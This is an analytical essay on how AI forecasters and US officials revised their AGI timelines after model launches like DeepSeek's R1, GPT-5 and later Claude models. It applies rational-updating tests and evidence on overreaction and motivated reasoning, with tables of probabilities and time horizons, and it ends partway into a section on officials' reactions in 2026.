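Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. After he spent an hour or two on instructions, the agents completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor. On a difficult AI research task, the agents made a few days' to just over a week's progress. They chose weak ideas, spent most of their effort on small adjustments and wasted time waiting for experiments to finish.

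The type of task therefore matters much more than any single launch. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months of progress if time horizons double every four months. The shorter horizon on companies' own tasks puts models four to six months behind METR's trend. Naam's much larger gap at OpenAI was for an 80% success rate, while Greenblatt's estimate is for 50%. Naam thinks the gap on internal work is growing rapidly, but Greenblatt thinks it is not.

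Tests of office work show a similar split. Wiblin describes GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-defined tasks from 44 occupations. In September 2025 the best models beat human professionals on about 40% of them. By July 2026 graders preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time, though by then the graders were AI systems. On AA-Briefcase, which requires a month's work with thousands of disorganised files, the same model met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time.

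Greenblatt's discovery led him to raise his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to slightly below 30%, a little more than doubling the odds. His evidence was long trials of his own and several models that had beaten his expectations, which is far more than a launch provides. He did not raise the estimate further because most AI research is either expensive to check or requires judgement, which he thinks is improving substantially more slowly than models' general ability to work as agents.

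### Which evidence bears on which forecast

The right evidence depends on what a forecaster is trying to date.

| Question | Most relevant evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is AI improving? | Scores of many models on the same tests with the same harness | Leaked answers, faulty tests and cheating |
| How useful are today's models? | Trials that measure time or finished work | Results arrive after newer models have come out |
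| When will AI automate AI research? | Success on companies' own research tasks, especially those that need judgement | Companies choose what to publish |
| When will AI automate most knowledge work? | Revenue, and performance on whole jobs that are hard to check | Human bottlenecks can hide a gain in capability |

Users' impressions of a new model are most useful for finding what the tests leave out, such as GPT-5's untidy code. They are much less useful for estimating the size of an effect, since the programmers in METR's trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR advises AI companies that want to track their own speed-up to ask managers how much more valuable their employees' work has become, rather than rely on employees' sense of their own speed.

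Slow growth in releases is weak evidence for a late AGI. In the worked example above, output can rise by at most a third while people still do part of the job, however good AI becomes at the rest. That limit disappears only when AI can do the human part too, so releases could grow slowly until shortly before AGI and then speed up sharply. Patel disagrees, because he thinks companies would adopt AI faster than they hire people if it could do the work. An AI could read all of a firm's messages and files within minutes, and the firm would avoid the risk of a bad hire. His argument is strong against the claim that today's models are already as capable as staff, but it doesn't rule out a sharp rise in releases shortly before AGI.

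## How far forecasters moved, and whether they moved too far

Greenblatt, the Metaculus crowd and *AI 2027* all moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. This reversal looks like overreaction, but it could also be a sound response to evidence that pointed to later dates in 2025 and earlier ones in 2026.

### Testing for overreaction

A critic who says a forecaster overreacted must show how large a change the evidence justified, which is usually the point in dispute. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Augenblick and Rabin devised a test that avoids this problem by using only the forecaster's own probabilities.

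A sound forecaster's possible revisions balance out in advance, so she cannot predict which way she will next change her mind. Augenblick and Rabin prove that this also limits how much she can move. They measure her movement by squaring each change in her probability, p, and adding up the squares. They measure her uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero when she is certain. For a sound forecaster, on average:

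sum of squared changes = fall in p(1 − p)

One of their examples is a person who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance that both land heads. Her estimate starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, her estimate drops to zero, a movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, her estimate rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100% after the second toss, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so her average movement is 0.1875, the same as her starting uncertainty. Someone whose average movement is much larger than her starting uncertainty is changing her mind without learning enough to justify it.

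Greenblatt also started at 25%, his probability at the beginning of 2025 that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

| Date | Greenblatt's probability | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 0.1875 | |
| August 2025 | 15% | 0.1275 | 0.0100 |
| April 2026 | 26% | 0.1924 | 0.0121 |

He changed his mind twice, for a total movement of 0.0221, but his uncertainty rose slightly, by 0.0049, instead of falling. This pattern is consistent with overreaction.

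However, the rule holds only on average, and two changes are far too few to show a bias. If Greenblatt had stopped in August 2025, his movement would have been 0.01 and his uncertainty would have fallen by 0.06, which would look like underreaction. For a single change, the result depends only on whether the forecaster moved towards 50% or away from it.

Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, and Greenblatt's total is less than a hundredth of that. They also give a limit for one person's forecasts on one question, followed until the answer is known. If u is the person's starting uncertainty, a sound forecaster's movement exceeds u + √(19u(1.5 − u)) at most 5% of the time. For someone who starts at 25%, the limit is about 2.35, so Greenblatt would have to swing between 25% and 75% ten times to exceed it. The limit is cautious,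 but no published AGI forecast comes close to it.

Combining several AGI questions would not help much. A question that starts at 50% produces an average movement of 0.25 by the time it resolves, so a critic would have to follow about 12 of them until they resolve to reach a total of 3. AGI questions also respond to the same news, so 12 of them provide much less information than 12 unrelated ones.

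The test does work on large groups. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who changed their forecasts a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on Betfair, a large betting exchange, moved by about the right amount after the researchers removed rapid fluctuations. The average person's forecasts therefore probably move somewhat too much, and the same may be true of AGI forecasters, but that does not show that any particular change was too large.

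### Dates that slip without any news

Many AGI forecasters publish only a median date, and the test does not work for dates. A change of 0.5 in a probability is always large, because probabilities run from zero to one. Whether a five-year change in a date is large depends on how uncertain the forecaster was, and it would be small for someone whose range covered a century.

A median date can also move predictably even if the forecaster's reasoning is sound. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 13% chance of arriving in any year in which it has not yet arrived. Her median is always five years away, so it slips by a year for every year that passes without AGI, although she has learned nothing about the pace of progress. Her probabilities are still consistent. In 2025 she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If a year passes without it, she lowers this to 43%. The 13% chance that AGI arrives during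 that year, which would raise the probability to 100%, balances the possible decrease.

80,000 Hours reports that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved back 28 months between the start of 2025 and January 2026, from July 2031 to November 2033. The remaining wait grew by only 16 months, from six and a half years to nearly eight, because a year had passed in the meantime. Whether a year without AGI was a reason to push the date back depends on how likely forecasters had thought AGI was in 2025. If they had given it no chance, its absence was no reason to change the forecast, and something else must explain all 28 months.

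We can't tell from two dates a year apart how much of the change came before GPT-5. But GPT-5's shortfall amounted to only a month or two, so most of the lengthening must have had other causes. By late July 2026, the median on Metaculus's own list of questions was back at October 2032. That was 15 months later than the median at the start of 2025, but the remaining time was slightly shorter.

### Greenblatt's two changes of mind

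At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought AI might progress very fast that year. He later wrote that this could have meant models with an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of that. It was much closer to his July forecast because he had lowered his expectations by then.

He gave his reasons in July, before GPT-5 came out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had both disappointed him. No company had released a model that was much better because of a larger pretraining run. OpenAI had announced o3 seven months earlier and had released nothing substantially better at software since then. xAI seemed to have scaled up its training a great deal without getting far ahead, though he gave this less weight because xAI might have done it badly. He worried that he was still relying on old beliefs and had not lengthened his timeline enough.

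In August, writing for Redwood Research, he cut his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The 2029 estimate fell more, as one would expect from evidence against a sudden acceleration. He gave AI only a 25% chance of doing month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, since that would require the time horizon to double every 96 days. He also saw some reason in the year's results to raise the 2033 figure, because steady progress made him more willing to extrapolate the trend and less worried that AI had begun to level off soon after GPT-4.

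When a reader asked Greenblatt whether he was making too much of a single model, he replied in the comments at Redwood Research (2025) that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the launch had only prompted him to write up his changes for the year. He suggested that "my timeline updates from 2025 as of GPT-5" would have been a more accurate title. Most of the evidence on his July list was months old, which supports his account. Forecasters who publish when a big model comes out seem to change their minds at launches even if the change has been building for months.

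His 2026 update began with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, which both did significantly better than he expected. He wrote at Redwood Research that this "isn't that much of an update by itself", because we should expect some models to be fairly large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 also beat his expectations, which he had raised after Opus 4.5.

METR's measurements give a rough check on his judgement. In August 2025 he expected time horizons to double about every 170 days. In 2026 he estimated that they had doubled about every three and a half months (106 days) during 2025. The table shows the time horizons each pace would produce, starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on METR's newer tasks.

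| Model | Days after GPT-5 | Prediction at 170 days | Prediction at 106 days | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 5 h 34 min | 7 h 16 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 182 | 7 h 29 min | 11 h 43 min | about 12 h |

Opus 4.5 almost exactly matched Greenblatt's slower August pace, while Opus 4.6 matched the faster one. If METR's estimates have a standard error of 0.52 doublings, the Opus 4.5 result was 1.4 times as likely under the slower pace, and the Opus 4.6 result was 2.3 times as likely under the faster one. Together, the two results are only 1.6 times as likely under the faster pace. That ratio may be too high, since the Opus 4.6 estimate depends heavily on a few tasks.

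The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was stronger evidence. In May 2026, METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, compared with about 11 hours if time horizons had doubled every 170 days. Greenblatt had already shortened his timeline by then, partly because of his own trials of agents and partly because he expected companies to use much more computing power to train models in 2026.

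His headline figure in April 2026 was "a bit below 30%", but that was for a weaker milestone he calls parity, the point at which the leading AI company would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. For full automation, which his earlier figures of 25% and 15% referred to, he said perhaps 26%. That is almost exactly where he started, but with two and a half years left instead of four, the same probability means he thought AI was closer to full automation.

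The trend line accounts for only part of this change. One reader pointed out that, at the recent pace, AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in February 2029, only about six months earlier than Greenblatt had calculated after GPT-5, while his median for full automation had moved earlier by about two years. Greenblatt replied that he also expected faster progress, more help from AI in doing AI research, and doubling times that start shrinking sooner. These are mostly judgements about what happens after the trend METR can measure, so they are harder for others to check.

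Greenblatt calls his numbers unstable. He said he had lengthened his timeline moderately within a single week, just by thinking about it more. The difference between 25% and 26% is therefore meaningless, and some of the ten points he took off in August 2025 could also be noise.

### How the *AI 2027* writers moved

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, update their forecasts regularly through their organisation, the AI Futures Project. When they began work on the scenario in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. Lifland says in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that this median had moved somewhat later by the time they published in April 2025. It moved later even as excitement over o1, o3 and R1 shifted the mood in Silicon Valley towards earlier dates.

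They then lengthened their timelines by one or two years because of a gap in their own model. According to 80,000 Hours, their first version did not account for improvements becoming harder to find as AI advances, which means companies need more and more research effort to keep the same pace. They could have corrected this without any new launch.

In April 2026 they moved earlier again. The table shows these changes next to forecasts from Greenblatt and Metaculus, which each concern a different milestone.

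| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | 15% (August 2025) | 26% (April 2026) |
| Metaculus median | First general AI system | November 2033 (January 2026) | October 2032 (July 2026) |
| Kokotajlo's median | Automated coder | Late 2029 (around the start of 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland's median | Automated coder | Early 2032 (around the start of 2026) | Mid-2030 (April 2026) |

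An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. This milestone is slightly weaker than the "superhuman coder" the group used in 2025, so comparing forecasts for the two exaggerates any move to an earlier date. Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their median forecasts for AI that matches top human experts earlier by about a year and a half.

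They gave several reasons. Coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months, METR's time horizons had kept growing quickly, and Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year only nine months after its release. They also compared events with *AI 2027* and estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed, which would bring an automated coder in 2028. They gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who still expected automation sooner than they did.

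Their next update, in the summer of 2026, moved their dates only slightly earlier, but it changed what the forecasts mean. They now forecast when AI would arrive if it came as fast as the technology allows. They had never made clear whether their earlier dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of them had assumed governments would not. Plotting all their forecasts on one line would make part of this clarification look like a change of mind.

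They also stopped relying on the time horizon alone, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have. They now prefer to track how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programming at the leading companies twice as fast, that the speed-up beyond normal speed would double every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up beyond normal speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and points to spring 2028. Methods based on time horizons and on revenue gave Kokotajlo much the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But the writers chose the inputs for all three methods themselves, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views.

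People who expect AI to advance quickly have a mixed record on short-term questions. 80,000 Hours describes a study of predictions that a group of them made at the start of 2025. They were about right on average on measures of AI ability, but they expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30 billion. Their accuracy on ability is some support for their judgement of capabilities over a single year, but it doesn't show that they know how far those capabilities are from AGI.

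Helen Toner, a policy researcher cited by 80,000 Hours, noted that the sceptics Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun once thought human-level AI was decades away, if it came at all, and now put it at about ten years. That shift took longer than the 2025 swing on Metaculus but was several times larger.

### How good forecasters respond to news

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examines how forecasters' updating habits relate to their accuracy, using more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year forecasting tournament. The most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps. Less skilled forecasters tended to re-enter their first estimate or to make rare, large revisions.

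Forecasters who updated often knew more, were more open-minded, looked at more information and improved over time. Those who made small changes did better mainly because their first estimates were better and needed less correction, so a forecaster with a poor first estimate would not become accurate just by making smaller changes. Training did help, however. The researchers explain in Scientific American that they gave a random half of the forecasters an hour of training, and that this group then updated more often, in smaller steps and more accurately.

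Greenblatt's two changes averaged about ten percentage points and came eight months apart, which looks more like how the weaker forecasters updated. But Atanasov and colleagues had every estimate that people entered, whereas Greenblatt's blog posts show only where he stood on two occasions. The tournament also ran in seasons of nine or ten months and showed people their scores along the way, and nobody forecasting AGI has had that kind of feedback on the main question.

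Even careful people misjudge how strong a piece of evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people clues of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People made too much of weak clues and too little of strong ones. They treated the weakest as if they were twice as strong as they were. The researchers summarised the pattern in a formula:

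perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. People react correctly to evidence with a ratio of about 1.8, overreact to weaker evidence and underreact to stronger evidence. The table shows the formula applied to the three likelihood ratios worked out earlier for GPT-5's time horizon.

| What GPT-5's result helped to decide | True likelihood ratio | How strong it would seem |
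|---|---|---|
| Seven-month against four-month doubling | 1.1 | 1.16 |
| Steady progress against a stall | 1.6 | 1.64 |
| Steady progress against a sudden acceleration | 32 | 9.6 |

If people treat AI news as they treated the clues, they would misjudge most the one thing GPT-5 showed clearly, that no sudden acceleration was under way, and would adjust their timelines too little in response. This habit can't explain why so many commentators saw a plateau, because it changes how strong the evidence seems but not which way it points, and GPT-5's result pointed slightly away from a stall. Launch framing is a better explanation for that mistake.

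In the experiment, people also bought too many weak clues and too few strong ones, and gave too little weight to how many clues they had. Someone with these habits would follow every launch closely and undervalue a trend based on dozens of models.

Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern where people had money at stake. They examined more than five million transactions on a sports betting market and over four million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far away and too little when it was close. For the share index, the switch came about two weeks before the options expired. Nearly every forecast puts AGI years away, and this research predicts the most overreaction to each day's news when the outcome is distant. The comparison with AGI forecasts is loose, because a market price combines many people's beliefs with their attitudes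 to risk.

### Bond prices around launches

Investors have also responded to launches. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied the interest rates on US government bonds before and after 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began before the releases, perhaps because outside experts sometimes had early access.

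Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether the Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier or later around each one. Rates fell mainly around the releases where the date moved earlier. The pattern held when they dropped any one, two or three releases, and when they allowed for other economic news.

The direction of the change is puzzling, because interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to make everyone much richer or fear that it will kill them. Either belief gives them less reason to save. On the simplest economic model, the average release made investors expect slightly slower growth, by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or a slightly lower chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi also suggest that good news about AI might shift wealth towards people who save more, or make US government debt look safer. They conclude that they cannot tell from their data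 which explanation is right.

The study is therefore decent evidence that investors treat launches as news about more than technology companies. The effect lasted for weeks, but it isn't enough to work out investors' AGI timelines or to tell whether investors moved too far.

Even when the general AI date moved later after a release, forecasts on other Metaculus questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, became more optimistic about AI on average. A launch can therefore push back the median date and still raise the forecast probability of AGI within 15 years. Whether it counts as good or bad news for AGI depends on which question is used.

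### Whether lengthening timelines in 2025 was a mistake

The shortening of timelines in 2026 doesn't show that forecasters were wrong to lengthen them in 2025, because a sound forecast can reverse. Greenblatt's 15% would have been consistent with a 40% chance of later rising to 26% and a 60% chance of falling to about 8%, because the weighted average of those outcomes is 15%. A sound forecaster at 15% can have up to a 58% chance of reaching 26% at some later point. His return to 26% was therefore ordinary and is barely evidence against his August figure.

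Forecasters should be judged on whether they used the evidence available at the time, and Greenblatt largely did. He had said fast progress in 2025 was a real possibility, and when the year's models did not show it, he roughly halved his odds of early automation. In the worked example with invented numbers, GPT-5's launch alone cut the odds of AGI by the end of 2027 by a similar proportion, and Greenblatt also had seven months of earlier releases to go on. Some of the evidence that later changed his mind did not exist in August. METR had not yet published the newer estimates that raised GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes, and Anthropic had not released Opus 4.5.

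He did underestimate how well models would do on software tasks that are easy to check, and new evidence exposed the mistake. He could in principle have worked out in 2025 why such tasks suit AI so well, so his lower probability in August was probably somewhat too low. He would have made the same mistake if GPT-5 had never come out.

The *AI 2027* writers had good reason to lengthen their timelines in 2025 because they were fixing a flaw in their model. They later shortened their timelines, but that didn't undo the fix. The Metaculus crowd is harder to judge. Some forecasters were probably responding to the rising cost of running AI agents, which was a reasonable concern at the time, though later evidence weakened it. Anyone who moved a date by two years because of GPT-5 alone overreacted, whatever happened next. So did those who concluded that progress had stopped, because the measurements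 available in August 2025 were already evidence against that.

The forecasters who shortened their timelines in 2026 may in turn have moved too far, as Wiblin suspected that February. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo moved in the same direction, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since they read the same results and discuss each other's forecasts. Kokotajlo has said he partly defers to Greenblatt and Lifland when he estimates how fast AI's help to programmers is growing. But Greenblatt made a prediction that people can test long before AGI arrives. He expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at easily checked software projects that take people years or even decades, provided the projects need no new ideas.

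## Whether US officials changed their minds or cited what suited them

Forecasters such as Greenblatt publish probabilities, so anyone can measure how much their forecasts changed. American officials responded to the same launches in speeches, interviews and social media posts, usually while defending a policy. To judge whether a launch changed an official's mind, we need to know what they said about it, which question they were answering, and what they had said and done before.

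### What officials said about R1

On 27 January 2025, the day of Nvidia's record loss, President Trump called the release of DeepSeek's R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" in *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (Trump, 2025). He also called it a positive development, because American companies could adopt the method and get the same result for less. He said "nobody really knows" if the claims from China were true. When a reporter later asked whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, he said no and called it "a very good development", according to the Internet Governance Project (2025).

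David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited R1 to defend Trump's cancellation of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required some developers to share safety test results with the government. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) quotes his post on X that R1 "shows that the AI race will be very competitive". He said Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" (Fox Business, *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*).

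Sacks was more exact on television the next day. He estimated that the United States led by three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He considered R1 comparable to o1, which was about four months older, and thought DeepSeek had probably trained its model on the outputs of OpenAI's. He also defended spending on data centres, arguing that American companies could adopt DeepSeek's methods and still gain from having more chips. METR later put the lead at about seven months, so Sacks's estimate was reasonable, and much closer than the claim that China had caught up.

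Sacks had weaker grounds for connecting R1 to Biden's order. He offered no evidence that the order had slowed any American company, and Meyer points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules of its own. On Fox News, Sacks instead blamed the companies' complacency and their attention to diversity programmes. Trump had cancelled the order the week before the panic over R1, so the panic cannot have been his reason.

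These remarks were about competition, cost and security. Neither man gave a date for AGI or said that R1 had changed one.

### What Sacks and Krishnan claimed after GPT-5

On 9 August 2025, two days after GPT-5's launch, Sacks began a post on X with "The Doomer narratives were wrong." ("Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.) He wrote that these narratives assumed a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. He saw the opposite happening and called the situation "Goldilocks", though he allowed that it could change. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces the full post.

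| Sacks's claim | What it is about | What it implies about AGI dates |
|---|---|---|
| The leading models cluster around similar scores, and companies keep overtaking each other | Takeoff and competition | No takeoff had begun by August 2025 |
| Models are specialising in coding, mathematics or personality | Competition | Almost nothing |
| Open models offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost | Cost and spread | Almost nothing |
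| People must still set models' goals, prompt them and check their work | What models could do that month | Full automation had not arrived |
| Predictions of mass job loss are "as overhyped as AGI itself" | Jobs and AGI | AGI is further off than enthusiasts think, but he gives no date |

Most of the post is about market structure and takeoff, and only the last claim comes close to an AGI forecast. Sacks also praised "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" and did not name GPT-5. Commentators who said that week that progress had plateaued made a different claim.

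In the weeks after the launch, Sriram Krishnan wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He promised to explain his reasons separately.

### The best case for Sacks's reading

If a company's AI had begun to speed up its own development substantially, that company should have been pulling away from its competitors. In August 2025 no company was pulling away, and different companies led on different tests. Sacks was using evidence from several developers and tests, which is much better than judging the field by one disappointing model.

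People could also reach his conclusion without being disappointed by GPT-5. The economist Tyler Cowen, who endorsed the post on Marginal Revolution, was "quite pleased" with the model but still thought it counted against extreme scenarios, both utopian and destructive.

In July 2026, almost a year after Sacks's post, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A company with far less computing power than the leaders could still overtake them on some tasks.

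Part of his argument is about power rather than forecasting. He thinks the most likely bad outcome is an alliance of corporate and state power, with safety rules turned into censorship. Five strong American companies make that harder than one would, whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050.

### What the clustering of models cannot show

The absence of a takeoff in August 2025 was strong evidence that one had not already begun, but very weak evidence that one would not start later. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities.

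| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of seeing clustered models in August 2025 | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takeoff is already under way | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| A takeoff will start within ten years | 35% | 85% | 35% |
| There will be no takeoff within ten years | 60% | 90% | 64% |

Someone who held these views should have nearly dropped the idea that a takeoff was in progress, but kept the same estimate of the chance of a later one. Even in *AI 2027*, AI does not take over AI research until 2027, so the absence of a takeoff in August 2025 was little evidence against a later one.

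Clustering also measures the distance between companies, but an AGI date depends on how fast they are all advancing. Five companies could reach AGI within a few months of each other. Sacks himself wrote that vigorous competition "propels innovation forward", which, if true, would bring AGI closer.

He was also comparing public products, and a takeoff would show up inside a company before it showed up in its products. Market positions can also change quickly. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* describes how Google came to dominate internet search after the industry had seemed settled.

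Sacks's observation that models need constant prompting and checking was accurate when he wrote it, but it became outdated sooner than his point about competition. Claude Opus 4.5 came out three and a half months later, and programmers began handing whole projects to agents. On jobs, Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, cites a survey that found a 140% jump in layoffs that July, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". The survey is weak evidence against Sacks, since companies can blame technology for cuts they would have made anyway.

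Krishnan's claim fails for the simpler reason that GPT-5 was not strong enough evidence to prove it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the launch lowered the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 from 15% to 8%, a likelihood ratio of about 2. Lowering it from 15% to 1%, which is roughly what "proven wrong" suggests, would take a ratio of about 17.

### How motivated updating differs from overreaction

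Motivated updating means accepting or discounting evidence according to whether it suits a position already held. Overreacting means changing one's beliefs too much, whichever way the evidence points. Telling the two apart may require a second launch that points the other way from the first.

Suppose three officials each think there is a 50% chance of AGI within ten years. They first see a disappointing launch, which was 1.5 times as likely if AGI won't arrive by then, and later an impressive one, which was 1.5 times as likely if it will. The two launches should cancel out, leaving each official at 50%.

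| Official | After the disappointing launch | After the impressive launch |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs both correctly | 40% | 50% |
| Overreacts, treating each ratio as 4 | 20% | 50% |
| Counts only evidence for a late AGI | 40% | 40% |

The estimate of an official who overreacts swings widely but ends up correct. A motivated official makes no visible mistake after the first launch, but his estimate still drifts. After ten pairs of launches, he would give AGI a chance of about 2%, even though the evidence within each pair cancelled out. Someone who overreacts needs to learn how noisy a single launch is, but a motivated official could already know that and apply it only to unwelcome news.

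Outside a laboratory, it is hard to prove that people are updating toward what they want to believe, because people with different starting beliefs should respond differently to the same news. Someone with good grounds to expect slow progress is right to suspect an error when one test shows a huge leap. Michael Thaler found a way around this problem in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). He asked Americans factual questions on politically charged subjects such as crime, immigration and climate change. For each question, they gave the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

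Each participant then received a message that the true answer was higher, or lower, than this guess. The message came from either a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and the participant estimated the chance that it came from the truthful one. Participants thought the answer was as likely to be higher as lower, so they should have expected each source to send "higher" half the time. The likelihood ratio was 1, and the message gave no information about which source sent it. People still trusted the source more when its message favoured their political side. Their starting beliefs about the answer cannot explain this, because Thaler had the message compare the answer with each participant's own guess.

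Three rough tests can help show whether a White House adviser changed his mind because of a launch or cited it because it suited him. If he held the same views before the launch, the launch probably did not produce them. If a policy came before the launch, the launch cannot have caused it. If he gives evidence against his views as much weight as evidence for them, he is probably not updating selectively. The first test proves little by itself, because a well-founded opinion can also stay the same after good news. The third test is the most informative but the hardest to apply.

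### What Sacks believed before GPT-5

Sacks had dismissed the most alarming AI forecasts well before August 2025. In May he said on the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts, that worries about superintelligence and job losses were legitimate but that people were hyping them "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". He also suspected Anthropic of having an agenda. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), an admiring piece on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, quotes the remarks directly.

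Sacks was also stressing competition before GPT-5 launched. In a 26 July thread celebrating what he called a historic week for AI policy, Sacks (2025) put the race with other countries first among the week's themes. In his August post on thezvi, Mowshowitz likewise describes him as repeating what he had said ever since he joined the administration. GPT-5 gave Sacks a new example but barely changed his opinion, so the charge of overreaction does not fit him.

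Less is known about Krishnan. He called the idea of imminent AGI harmful as well as wrong, which suggests he had disliked it for some time. But he also wrote that it was "now" proven wrong, which presents the launch as settling the matter.

### Which decisions came before which launch

The order of events in 2025 leaves little room for either launch to have caused the administration's main AI decisions.

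| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| The same week | Trump cancels Biden's order on AI |
| 27 January | Technology shares fall, and Trump and Sacks comment on DeepSeek |
| April | The administration restricts sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules |
| May | It drops Biden's "diffusion rule", which would have limited the AI chips most countries could buy, and announces a large chip deal with the United Arab Emirates |
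| July | It tells Nvidia that H20 sales can resume, and publishes its AI Action Plan |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 9 August | Sacks publishes his "Goldilocks" post |
| The following days | News emerges that Nvidia and AMD will give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China |

R1 could have influenced the April restriction, since the panic had drawn attention to Chinese AI. But the May and July decisions loosened controls, though no launch in between had shown that China was further behind. According to Meyer, Robert Trager, an AI governance expert at Oxford, had expected Trump to keep the controls on the most powerful chips and probably to favour the diffusion rule. People also drew opposite lessons about export controls from R1. Some saw proof that the controls were futile, while Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that they had cut China's training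 capacity by only 10% to 15% so far and would need another year or two to have a large effect.

Mowshowitz doubted GPT-5's influence because of the same chronology, writing that "causation doesn't run backwards in time". The government had agreed to let the sales resume before the launch, although the revenue-sharing arrangement became public afterwards. Transformer noted reports that the White House's technology policy staff had not vetted the arrangement, which makes it even less likely that officials based it on GPT-5's scores.

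### What people in Washington reported

Several accounts describe a change of mood. The *Financial Times* wrote, citing analysts, that AGI was no longer considered a risk and that Washington's focus had "switched" to spreading American chips and models. Mowshowitz objected that spreading them had already been the administration's stated priority for months. A week after the launch, Transformer argued that GPT-5 had made an AI slowdown look inevitable. It predicted that policymakers would pick this up and that preparing for much more powerful AI would seem less urgent, and its main fear was that people like Sacks would acquire a false sense of security. It did not report what officials thought.

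Dave Kasten's account of the questions he was getting in Washington is the most direct testimony. He suggested that the people asking were so easily persuaded because some were not allowed to use certain AI models at work and so, at home, used only the one they already knew. People in that position can't compare models for themselves and have to rely on headlines.

The chronology and these accounts can both be right, because they describe different people. The senior officials who made chip policy had settled views before August. The staff, lobbyists and researchers around them may well have changed their minds, and some probably overreacted. The launch could plausibly have affected policy indirectly, by weakening the people who would have argued against those officials, but nobody has shown that it did. Even that week, members of Congress from both parties attacked the revenue-sharing deal.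 Among Republicans, Representative Don Bacon called it "not a good deal" and Representative John Moolenaar questioned its legal basis.

### How the same officials treated the models of 2026

Claude Opus 4.5 and the models after it were evidence for faster progress, so they show whether officials gave such evidence equal weight.

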